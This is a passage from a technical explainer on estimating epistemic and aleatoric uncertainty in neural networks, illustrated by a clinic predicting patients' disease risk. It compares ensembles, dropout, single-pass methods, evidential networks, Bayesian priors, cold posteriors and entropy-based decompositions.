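Training randomness contributed more than data variability in every task, which helps explain why an ensemble that varies only the seed works as well as it does. The small ensembles probably understate its contribution, because an average of four or ten networks still depends somewhat on their particular seeds, and the calculation counts that remaining effect as data variability.

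The ordinary ensemble's estimate appears to be about 78% of the bootstrap total (the sum of the two parts) for the ten-category photographs, but only 54% for the skin lesions, the task with the fewest training cases.

The theory also accounts least for the larger part, the effect of the seed. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that its parameters are identifiable, so that enough data would single out one best model. If training always found that model, the seed would make no difference. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an ensemble measures than of the claim that it estimates a Bayesian quantity.

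Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want less uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. A bigger ensemble would make the average prediction for patient B more stable, but the average would probably stay near 0.5, and the doctor would be no closer to knowing whether B has the disease. Neither part of the total includes the choice of method or the differences between hospitals, which greatly widened the range of risk estimates for ovarian tumours. A clinic that wants its estimate to include them has to vary them on purpose.

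### What each method costs

The table below compares the main methods. The computing requirements and ratings come mostly from Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, with five members per ensemble and 50 passes for dropout and variational inference. "High" means about as good as a deep ensemble, "medium" means clearly better than a single network's highest predicted probability, and "low" means about as good as that probability or worse.

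| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights stored | Passes per case | Rating on out-of-distribution inputs | Rating on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | high | high |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 50 | medium | medium |
| Mean-field variational inference | about 2 | 2 | 50 | medium | medium |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus the Hessian | 1, plus a covariance | 1 | low | medium |
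| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | about 300,000 | 720 | 720 | medium | medium |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | just over 1 | 1 batch | low | low |
| Last-layer ensemble | 1 | just over 1 | 1 batch | low to medium | medium |
| SNGP | 1 | about 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium to high |
| DDU | 1, plus a density model | about 1 | 1 | high | medium to high |
| Evidential and related networks | 1 | 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium |

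The ratings summarize studies that used different networks, datasets and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The ratings for last-layer ensembles are partly inferred from the method's design.

The survey describes the computation needed to train Monte Carlo methods only as "high", so the figures for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo come from the 2021 reference experiment, which Izmailov and colleagues ran on hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialized chips for machine learning. The experiment made 60 million passes through the data, enough to train 300,000 networks at the 200 passes that Fort and colleagues used for a similar 20-layer network. Few organizations could run such an experiment even once, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at this scale is mainly useful for checking other methods.

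Which of the remaining methods needs the least computation depends on how often the clinic will use the model. Suppose the model trains for 200 passes through 50,000 cases, and processing a case in training takes about three times as much computation as a prediction. One training run then takes as much computation as 30 million predictions. A deep ensemble needs four extra runs, equivalent to 120 million predictions, but makes 45 fewer predictions per patient than dropout. Dropout therefore uses less computation in total until the clinic has seen about 2.7 million patients. A company that makes millions of predictions a day would soon use less computation with the ensemble, provided it has the memory for five networks. It can also run the five at the same time on separate processors.

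Adding networks to an ensemble brings diminishing returns. In the ImageNet experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from using more computation, so Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use equal amounts. They also cite evidence that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated, and a 2022 paper that obtained much of the benefit with less computation. Last-layer Laplace and dropout still don't match an ensemble on unfamiliar inputs, but a clinic would probably gain less per unit of computation than the gap in the ratings suggests.

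### Substitutes that share weights

BatchEnsemble gives all members one large matrix of weights per layer, W, and lets each member rescale it. Member m uses

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

where r_m and s_m are two short lists of numbers and the circle means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Five separate networks would need five million, while BatchEnsemble needs the original million plus 2,000 for each member, or 1,010,000 in all. The software can also run all the members together in one batch.

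Sharing weights brings this saving but reduces disagreement among the members. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members make nearly identical predictions. Each member's adjustments are small compared with the shared weights, and training pushes the shared weights in the same direction for all members. The clinic's five members would behave much like one network, so the doctor could learn very little from their agreement on patient B.

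A snapshot ensemble saves copies of a single network at intervals during training. The learning rate runs in cycles, and each rise moves the network away from the last saved solution before the rate falls and the network settles again. This needs only one training run, but five saved networks take up five times the memory of one. Fort and colleagues tested a related sampling method that also uses learning-rate cycles, and found that its networks differed from one another significantly less than networks trained from separate starts.

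The members of a last-layer ensemble use the same features and differ only in the final layer. Like last-layer Laplace, they therefore miss an unusual patient whose features look ordinary. The final layers may also become more alike during training, because a fixed set of features usually has only one best final layer. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it an open question how diverse such an ensemble can be. Some versions add a term to the loss to make the members' predictions differ more. Others, called TreeNets, let the members branch off earlier, which makes them more independent but requires more weights.

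### Methods that need a single pass

Some methods use a single network instead of an ensemble and measure how far a case lies from the training data. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the layers during training so that patients with very different records also get very different features. It replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but because of the constraint, an engineer cannot simply add it to a network that is already trained.

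Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) comes from the paper that compared handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. It constrains the features in a similar way, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each training category. DDU assigns high epistemic uncertainty to new cases where these Gaussians have little density. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by how evenly the network spreads its predicted probabilities. DDU can therefore distinguish clothing, whose features lie far from those of all the digits, from an ambiguous digit, whose features lie among them.

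However, distance from the data differs from disagreement between plausible models. Patient B might have a fairly common record for which two sets of models give opposite predictions. Five separately trained networks could reveal this disagreement, but a density model would give low uncertainty because many patients have similar records. Gillis and Trappenberg note that neither SNGP nor DDU represents uncertainty between different solutions, and that the reliability of single-pass estimates depends on the network's design and training.

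Grünefeld and colleagues try to estimate how much an ensemble's members would disagree without building an ensemble. Their method computes the gradient g, which lists how much the predicted probability would change if each weight changed slightly. If C is the covariance of the weights under the posterior, the variance of the prediction is approximately gᵀCg. Estimating C takes the most computation, so they assume that the weights are independent and equally uncertain. The variance is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which can be computed with one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified network. On a language model, this was 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that sample several answers.

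This crude assumption is defensible because the usual alternative, a Laplace approximation, estimates C from the training data, which developers of language models seldom publish. Anyone else has to use substitute texts, and the estimate then shows too little uncertainty on the topics those texts cover. Grünefeld and colleagues showed this with a model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. They compared each estimate with one based on all the topics. Assuming equal uncertainty gave a rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates based on a single group of topics.

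Other tests compared the gradient estimate with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small artificial problems. On the classification problems, the rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In a separate test with networks of increasing size, the correlation fell at intermediate sizes and then recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. Tests on larger networks, with variational inference as the reference, showed a similar dip and recovery, but these networks were still much smaller than the language models the method is intended for. The method was weaker when the task was to predict a number. On a nonlinear problem of this kind, its rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a Laplace approximation.

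The gradient method does not give the scale of the uncertainty, because nobody knows how uncertain each weight is. The clinic could rank its patients from least to most uncertain, but it could not say that B's predicted risk has a standard deviation of, say, 0.4. It also could not compare uncertainty between two models or work out what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on three language models' uncertainty estimates to recognize wrong answers, and it did no better than chance on a fourth model.

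### Evidential networks

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can output the two parameters of a Beta distribution for each case. It might output Beta(50, 50) for patient A, which is concentrated around 0.5, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) for patient B, which is densest near 0 and 1. After one forward pass, the doctor would have something that looks like a posterior. For more than two outcomes, the network uses a Dirichlet distribution instead of a Beta.

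The training data do little to make the network report these distributions accurately, because each patient has one outcome and no record shows how wide the distribution should be. If the loss scores only the average probability, both Beta distributions get the same score whatever the outcome, since both average 0.5. The data then cannot determine which one the network should report.

Alternatively, the loss can score every probability in the distribution and take the average. Under the usual logarithmic loss, where lower is better, Beta(50, 50) scores 0.70 and Beta(0.5, 0.5) scores 1.39. Both distributions average 0.5, and the lowest possible score at that average is 0.69, for a distribution concentrated entirely at 0.5. Because the logarithmic loss is convex, a distribution with any spread always scores worse than its own average would. Training therefore pushes the network's output toward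 zero epistemic uncertainty, even for kinds of patients that are rare in the training data.

Engineers prevent this by adding a penalty that pulls the distribution back towards a flat one. The distribution's width then depends on the strength of the penalty. If the penalty applies to every training case, training on ten times as many similar cases multiplies both the loss and the penalty by ten, so the best width stays the same, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen and Wornell, 2024) concludes that the epistemic uncertainty these networks learn does not vanish even with infinite data.

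*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examines such identifiability and convergence problems for categories, numerical outcomes and counts. They conclude that the resulting uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. A higher value may still indicate a less familiar patient, but the clinic should not read it as the width of a posterior.

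This may explain why evidential networks can score well on out-of-distribution inputs despite these flaws. Shen and Wornell argue that they work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as estimators of uncertainty. But Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs very far from the training data, unless engineers also train it on unfamiliar inputs or add a density model. Shen and Wornell found that incorporating uncertainty about the model itself makes the estimates more faithful, but this takes more computation.

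## Priors and the other assumptions behind the numbers

A Bayesian posterior depends on its prior, much as the width of an evidential network's output depends on a penalty the engineer chose. With a uniform prior, the clinic's estimate of its new treatment's success rate was 0.67 after three recoveries in four patients. Suppose instead that similar treatments have usually worked about half the time. The clinic could express this as a Beta(10, 10) prior, which puts 95% of its probability between 0.29 and 0.71. To update this prior, the clinic adds the three recoveries to the first number and the one failure to the second, which gives a Beta(13, 11) posterior with a mean of 13/24 = 0.54.

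The table adds a hopeful prior and supposes that the old treatment works for 60% of patients.

| Prior | Mean after 3 recoveries in 4 | Standard deviation | Chance that the new treatment is better | Mean after 300 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.67 | 0.18 | 66% | 0.75 |
| Beta(10, 10), sceptical | 0.54 | 0.10 | 29% | 0.74 |
| Beta(8, 2), hopeful | 0.79 | 0.11 | 94% | 0.75 |

After four patients, the clinic would keep the old treatment under the sceptical prior and switch under the other two. After 400, the new treatment has a more than 99.9% chance of being better under all three. The sceptical prior has the same effect as having already seen 10 of 20 patients recover. Those 20 imaginary patients make up 83% of the evidence in the small trial and 5% in the large one. The prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when epistemic uncertainty is highest.

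The prior changes the stated uncertainty as well as the estimate. The sceptical clinic reports a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.18 from the same four patients, and all of the extra certainty comes from its prior.

### Gaussian priors on a network's weights

Nobody has an opinion about the value of a single weight among a million in a neural network, as a doctor might about a success rate. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) say in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* that this is why most researchers choose the simplest prior, an independent Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. *BNNpriors* (2021), which describes a software library for trying out alternatives, attributes the choice to "simplicity and computational appeal".

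A prior that looks neutral about each of a model's weights can still strongly favor extreme predictions about patients. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of disease, log(p / (1 − p)), as a weighted sum of 100 measurements. For a patient whose measurements are all 1, weights with a standard deviation of 1 give log-odds with a standard deviation of 10. Of the models drawn from this prior, 77% would put the patient's risk below 5% or above 95%. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, only 0.3% of the models would do so.

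In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of check on a 20-layer network that sorts photographs into ten categories. They drew weights from a standard Gaussian prior and applied each resulting network to the training photographs. A typical network gave high probability to the same few categories whatever the photograph showed. Averaged over 100 such networks, the probabilities were close to even across the ten categories, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. Using a prior like this in a diagnostic network would mean assuming that nearly all patients have the same few diseases, without specifying which ones.

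The implied prior on predictions also changes with the design of the network. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) explains that, with Gaussian weights, the outputs become more heavy-tailed as the network gets deeper, meaning that extreme values become more common than under a Gaussian. Adding layers therefore changes the prior on predictions even if the prior on every existing weight stays the same.

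In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for a better prior by examining the weights of networks after ordinary training. Weights in fully connected networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and neighbouring weights in image-processing networks were correlated. Fully connected Bayesian networks made fewer errors on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with heavy-tailed priors than with Gaussian ones. The effect on uncertainty was less clear. Calibration got worse on the digits and improved on the clothing, but the networks trained on clothing became worse at recognizing when an image was unfamiliar.

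### The cold posterior effect

If the prior and likelihood are right, no other way of weighting the models should predict better on average than the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues found that deep networks often predict better with a sharpened posterior. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior. Using a cold posterior has the same effect as counting every training case 1/T times and raising the prior to the same power.

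In the clinic's small trial with a uniform prior, setting T = 0.1 would have the same effect as observing 30 recoveries in 40 patients instead of 3 in 4. The standard deviation would fall from 0.18 to 0.07, even though the clinic had treated only 4 patients.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the photograph classifier and a second network that judged whether film reviews were positive. At T = 1, both predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. The photograph classifier improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1, and the review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. The researchers also found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, at least two of them by accident because of coding errors.

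They then looked for the cause. Poor sampling seemed unlikely, because on small artificial problems their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and worked best at T = 1, as it should when the data come from the assumed model. The check described above had cast doubt on the photograph network's prior, but the effect remained at every prior variance they tried and grew stronger in larger networks.

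Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each photograph. Each altered copy adds some evidence, but the usual likelihood does not count it properly. When they switched augmentation off, they no longer saw the effect, and at T = 1 their Bayesian networks beat an ensemble of 50 on both of Wenzel's tasks. This is strong evidence for their explanation for the photograph classifier. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which the effect persisted under a likelihood designed to handle augmentation correctly, and notes that researchers have struggled to identify the conditions that produce it.

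The evidence about the prior is also mixed. Heavy-tailed priors removed the effect in Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks, so a bad prior probably contributed to it there. In their deeper image networks, correlated priors improved accuracy but slightly strengthened the effect.

Others suspect that the likelihood is wrong. If benchmark labels are more reliable than it assumes, each label should count as more than one observation, and a cold posterior partly corrects for this. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) argues that wrong assumptions produce the effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely. It also argues that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. For numerical outcomes with Gaussian noise, raising the likelihood to the power 4 is indeed the same as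 halving the assumed noise standard deviation. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier, similar claim about cold posteriors.

The approximation can cause the effect even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, mean-field variational inference gave a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.95 for a patient whose prediction depends on the difference between the weights. It also gives 0.62 when the prediction depends on their sum, as it does for most patients in the training data, but this is too wide because the exact value is 0.45.

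A temperature of 0.53 would correct the second patient's standard deviation to 0.45, but it would also reduce the first patient's to 0.45, less than a quarter of the correct value. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues found that cold posteriors helped on familiar inputs, but that a temperature above 1 worked better on unfamiliar ones. Their explanation cannot account for the original experiments, which used sampling, and they present it as an addition to the earlier explanations.

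The dispute is therefore now about which assumption fails in which setting, rather than about finding a single cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that software agents learning to play simple games, like image classifiers, did better at lower temperatures. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, cooling does not change predictions when data are plentiful. In the clinic's large trial, likewise, T = 0.1 leaves the estimated success rate at 0.75, but it cuts the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.007. An engineer who chooses the temperature by predictive accuracy could therefore understate epistemic uncertainty by a factor of three without seeing any change in accuracy.

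### When the approximation lets the prior take over

Mean-field variational inference can also give the prior far more influence than Bayes' rule does. In a wide network, its KL penalty for moving away from the prior can outweigh the data. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) calculates when this happens in a linear network with one hidden layer.

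Suppose such a network is trained on one standardized measurement from each of ten patients, the noise variance is 1, and the best-fitting slope is 0.5. For a very wide network, the exact posterior gives an average slope of 0.45. Their formula gives a slope of exactly 0 for the best mean-field approximation once the network has more than 25 hidden units, so it predicts the same value for every patient, as it would with no data. With 100 patients, the threshold is 2,500 units.

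Engineers often counter this by giving the penalty less weight, which amounts to lowering the temperature of the likelihood alone. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that this cannot fully repair the approximation. If the temperature falls as one over the square root of the width, the average prediction can match that of the exact posterior, but the variance stays at its prior value. If the temperature falls as one over the width, the variance can match, but the average prediction becomes the ordinary least-squares fit, as if there were no prior. The proof covers only linear networks, but earlier work had shown that some wide nonlinear mean-field networks also revert to the prior.

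### Assumptions inside ensembles and dropout

Some of the choices an engineer makes when training an ensemble act as a prior, even though the engineer never writes one down. Suppose no patient in the training data had a certain rare symptom. In a simple model with one weight per symptom, training never adjusts the weight for that symptom, so each member of the ensemble keeps its random starting value. The standard deviation of those values becomes the ensemble's uncertainty about the symptom, so starting with weights a tenth as large would give a tenth of the uncertainty.

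Regularization and stopping time also affect the ensemble's spread. Suppose a penalty on large weights shrinks each one by 0.1% per training step. The spread for the rare symptom then falls to 61% of its starting value after 500 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. By then, all the members give the symptom almost no weight, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that it is irrelevant. Deep networks behave less simply, but they involve the same choices about regularization and stopping time.

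In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer sets the spread more directly. With the weights held fixed, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation that a dropped unit contributes. Variational dropout, a related method, uses a prior whose total probability is infinite, and Arnstad and colleagues cite a finding that this irreparably damages the posterior.

The choice of architecture is also an assumption. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, argue that neural networks are so flexible that researchers can ignore uncertainty about which type of model is right. This is hard to reconcile with the ovarian-tumour experiment, in which risk estimates still varied widely with 10,000 training patients when the analysts' methods, the measurements and the hospitals varied.

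### Implicit and explicit priors in predicting prostate-cancer deaths

Blattmann and colleagues used one clinical task to compare methods with different priors. Their data came from 7,664 men with prostate cancer in an American screening trial, of whom 536 (7%) died of the disease within 13 years. Two of their models, an ensemble of 500 networks and a variational network with independent weights, have only an implicit prior on predictions. The third was SNGP, the single-network method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. Its explicit prior on predictions is that patients with similar features have similar risks, and that one patient's outcome is weak evidence about a very different patient.

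The three models performed almost equally well on the usual tests. Each had a 0.86 chance of ranking a man who died of the cancer above one who did not, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about one percentage point. Blattmann and colleagues then ranked the men by each model's epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the predicted log-odds. SNGP's predictions were worse for the men with higher uncertainty, as one would expect, but those of the ensemble and the variational network were better.

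To find out why, the researchers made an artificial dataset in which one coordinate determined how noisy the outcomes were and the other determined how many training cases there were. SNGP's uncertainty was high where cases were sparse and hardly depended on noise. The other two models' uncertainty followed the noise much more closely than the number of cases. The study's direct evidence about sparse data comes from this artificial example, because the study did not include an unfamiliar group of patients.

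The choice of measure accounts for part of the result. Suppose a clinic has seen 100 deaths among 200 patients of one type and 4 among 200 of another. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior variance of the log-odds is 0.02 for the first type and 0.23 for the second, despite the equal sample sizes. A correct posterior can therefore also have high variance at extreme probabilities, which Blattmann and colleagues treat as a bias in the ensemble. The ensemble's weak response to sparse data is better evidence against it. The researchers call their results "evidential rather than definitive" because they tested one clinical task and a few model designs.

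Doctors also need to know how an explicit prior affects predictions far from the training data. For a man unlike anyone in the trial, a model like SNGP should predict the average risk, here about 7%, with high uncertainty. A doctor who saw only the percentage might find it reassuring.

### Ways to check or replace a prior

One remedy is to put the prior on the predictions themselves. A Gaussian process does this by specifying how strongly the predictions for two patients are related. Suppose the clinic knew the log-odds of disease exactly for 60-year-olds, and used a common formula in which the correlation between the log-odds at ages d years apart is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²). A larger length scale ℓ means that risk changes more slowly with age. For 70-year-olds, the remaining standard deviation would be 47% of its prior value with a length scale of 20 years, 80% with 10 years, and 99% with 5 years.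 The answer still depends on the prior, but a doctor who has no way to judge a weight can say whether risk changes much in ten years.

Engineers can train a network to match such a process. Arnstad and colleagues also describe a prior that penalizes a network for predictions far from those of a simpler model. Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that the KL divergence from the prior can be infinite when the prior is a Gaussian process, because a network of fixed size may produce only functions to which the process assigns zero probability. Researchers have therefore proposed modified divergences. SNGP's built-in Gaussian process avoids the problem, although it depends on the earlier layers to determine which patients count as similar.

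In a prior predictive check, the engineer draws models from the prior before any training, applies them to real records, and asks whether the predictions look plausible. Wenzel and colleagues applied this check to their Gaussian prior. The check needs very little computation, and a doctor could help judge the results. But it can only rule out absurd priors. All three of the clinic's priors would probably pass, even though they lead to different treatments after four patients.

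The clinic can also report its results under several priors, as the first table does. This takes seconds for a single success rate, but it can take a lot of computation for networks. Fortuin and colleagues ran five chains of 2,700 passes through the data for each combination of prior, temperature, dataset and network. One line of such a table therefore takes as much training as 67 networks at 200 passes each. A clinic without that much computing power could vary the prior on the last layer only, but this would leave out uncertainty about the earlier layers, as last-layer methods usually do.

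A more thorough version uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers. For example, the set could include every Beta prior that carries the weight of two imaginary patients, with any expected recovery rate between 0 and 1. After 3 recoveries in 4 patients, the posterior mean lies between 3/6 = 0.50 and 5/6 = 0.83. After 300 in 400, it lies between 0.746 and 0.751. The range narrows as the number of patients grows. Credal deep ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among recent methods, produce interval-valued predictions from neural networks.

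The set of priors is itself an assumption. If each prior carried as much weight as 20 patients instead of two, the interval after four patients would run from 0.13 to 0.96. If the priors could carry any weight, however large, no amount of data would narrow the interval. When the interval crosses the treatment threshold, the data have not settled whether to treat, and the doctor needs some other basis for deciding.

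### Are explicit priors better than hidden ones?

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) report that medical researchers make little use of Bayesian prediction models, partly because they consider the models subjective. The usual defence is that every method makes assumptions, and a prior at least makes some of them explicit, so others can challenge them. For example, *Predicting the amputation risk for patients with diabetic foot ulceration* bases its priors on existing knowledge about risk factors and reports the resulting posteriors. Another hospital can use those posteriors as its priors and update them with data from its own patients, without either hospital sharing any records.

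This defence is much weaker for neural networks. A Gaussian prior on a million weights is an explicit formula, but it does not express anything a doctor believes about patients, and researchers usually choose it because it is easy to compute with. If they then adjust the temperature until the predictions improve, critics seem right to call the method ad hoc. Fortuin and colleagues also chose their better-fitting priors by looking at trained networks, which they acknowledge carries some risk of overfitting. People can usefully criticise a prior only when it concerns something they understand, such as a success rate or how quickly risk changes with age.

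A clinic could explain how an estimate depends on a prior by expressing the prior as a number of patients: "This estimate combines data from 4 patients with an assumption that counts as much as data from 20." It could also show how much the answer changes with the prior: "The chance that the new treatment is better is 66% if we assume nothing about similar treatments, and 29% if we assume they usually work half the time." After the larger trial, it could say that every prior it tried led to the same choice. For an ensemble, the clinic might explain that the five models differ only in their random starting points, and that different methods or data from another hospital could give a different risk. The clinic should test such wording on doctors and patients before relying on it.

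## How many predictions are reduced to one measure of epistemic uncertainty

The clinic could show the doctor all five predictions for patient B, but software that ranks thousands of patients, or raises an alarm when the models disagree too much, needs one number per patient. The usual method is to take the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, subtract the average uncertainty of the separate predictions, and treat the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

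### Splitting entropy and variance

Most researchers measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives disease a probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when p = 0.5, as for the toss of a fair coin. For any set of members,

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

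The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part.

Both patients have an average of 0.5, so both have a total of 1 bit. Each of A's five predictions also has an entropy of 1 bit, which leaves nothing for the epistemic part. For B, four predictions have an entropy of 0.286 bits and model 3's has 1 bit:

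(4 × 0.286 + 1) / 5 = 0.43

The epistemic part is therefore 0.57 bits. Dividing B's earlier sum of divergences, 1.98, by five and converting from natural to base-2 logarithms gives the same figure.

Variance splits in the same way. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance under the averaged prediction equals the average of p(1 − p) over the members plus the variance of p across them. For B, that is 0.25 = 0.088 + 0.162.

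| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Patient A, variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Patient B, entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 57% |
| Patient B, variance | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.162 | 65% |

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive both versions from one rule, based on a loss that penalizes bad predictions. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss achievable with the averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss after learning which member is right. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, or how much learning the right member would reduce the expected loss. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy version, and squared error gives the variance version.

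The value of information for patient B, 0.36, is a saving of the same kind, where the loss is the harm from a wrong decision. A saving based on the actual decision can differ sharply from mutual information. For the earlier patient with predictions from 0.3 to 0.95, mutual information is 0.18 bits, but the saving is zero because every model recommended treatment.

A doctor could easily misread "0.57 bits" as a 57% chance that the prediction is wrong. The scale also changes with the task, since mutual information can reach 1 bit for two outcomes but 2.3 bits with five models and ten possible diagnoses. The square root of the variance, 0.40, is easier to read because it is in the same units as the risk, but the usual rule of two standard deviations either way would give a risk between −0.30 and 1.30. B's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.29 bits under four of the models and 1 bit under model 3, so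 the average, 0.43, is not the right value under any of them. A later section covers experiments on whether people decide better when they see the two parts separately.

### Ignorance and conflict

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, and argued that mutual information lacks several of them. By their list, the measure should be highest under complete ignorance, rise when predictions spread out around the same average, and stay the same when all predictions shift by the same amount.

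Wimmer and colleagues represent complete ignorance by a uniform distribution, under which every probability of disease from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models predict 0 and half predict 1. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd, since someone whose models split this way already knows that the patient's record fully determines the outcome. Five models can show a milder contrast. Suppose the models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for patient C. These predictions are spread evenly, much like the uniform distribution, and their mutual information is 0.26 bits, less than half of patient B's.

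Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers who disagree about this example mean different things by "epistemic". Epistemic uncertainty is near its minimum if it means the number of models still possible, since only two remain, but at its maximum if it means disagreement, since one model gives 0 and the other 1. Researchers who measure it by distance from the training data, as deep deterministic uncertainty does, would need to know how many similar patients those data included. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the ignorance requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

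For a doctor deciding whether to order another test, it seems more useful for epistemic uncertainty to mean disagreement between models. If half the models give a diagnosis a probability of 0 and half give it 1, finding out which half is right would tell the doctor the diagnosis. If the predictions are instead spread uniformly between 0 and 1, learning the true probability would still leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis.

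The ignorance requirement also conflicts with the spreading requirement, and no measure can meet both in their strict forms. Replacing each probability p in the uniform distribution with 1 in a share p of cases and with 0 in the rest keeps the average at 0.5 but increases the spread. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise under the spreading requirement, but under the ignorance requirement it was already at its maximum for the uniform distribution.

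Mutual information meets the requirement about spreading, contrary to what Wimmer and colleagues claim. Moving predictions apart around a fixed average leaves total uncertainty unchanged but lowers the members' average entropy, because the entropy curve bends downwards. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it rises. The counterexample Wimmer and colleagues give compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it doesn't test this requirement. Sale and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, later proved that an entropy measure computed separately for each outcome satisfies the requirement.

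The objection about shifts is correct. Suppose two models give one patient risks of 0.45 and 0.55, and another patient risks of 0.01 and 0.11. The gap is the same, but mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first patient and 0.037 for the second. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform distributions from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference is much smaller than reported. Whether this behaviour is a fault is also debatable, because many doctors would care more about the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk than between 45% and 55%.

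Variance doesn't change when all the predictions shift equally, so it is 0.0025 for both pairs of predictions. Grünefeld and colleagues use it in their gradient method partly because they think it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. But variance also fails the ignorance requirement, because it is 0.083 for the uniform distribution and 0.25 for an even split between 0 and 1.

A more serious criticism concerns the aleatoric part. While the members disagree, nobody knows how noisy the outcome is. Wimmer and colleagues argue that, before any data arrive, both the total and the epistemic part should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtraction gives an aleatoric part of zero, even when outcomes are very noisy. They conclude that subtracting an ideal epistemic part from an ideal total could at best give a lower bound on the noise. The loss-based derivation by Sale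 and colleagues partly answers this criticism by justifying the subtraction as a statement about expected losses given what the members predict. On this reading, 0.43 bits is a fair expectation for patient B, though it is only as good as the five models it comes from.

### Two parts that rise and fall together

Wimmer and colleagues also tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on neural networks. They trained ten-member deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on handwritten digits and small photographs, using between 1% and 100% of the training images. Adding training images does not make each image clearer, so the aleatoric estimate should not fall much. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, it started high and fell as the training set grew, so it included some epistemic uncertainty.

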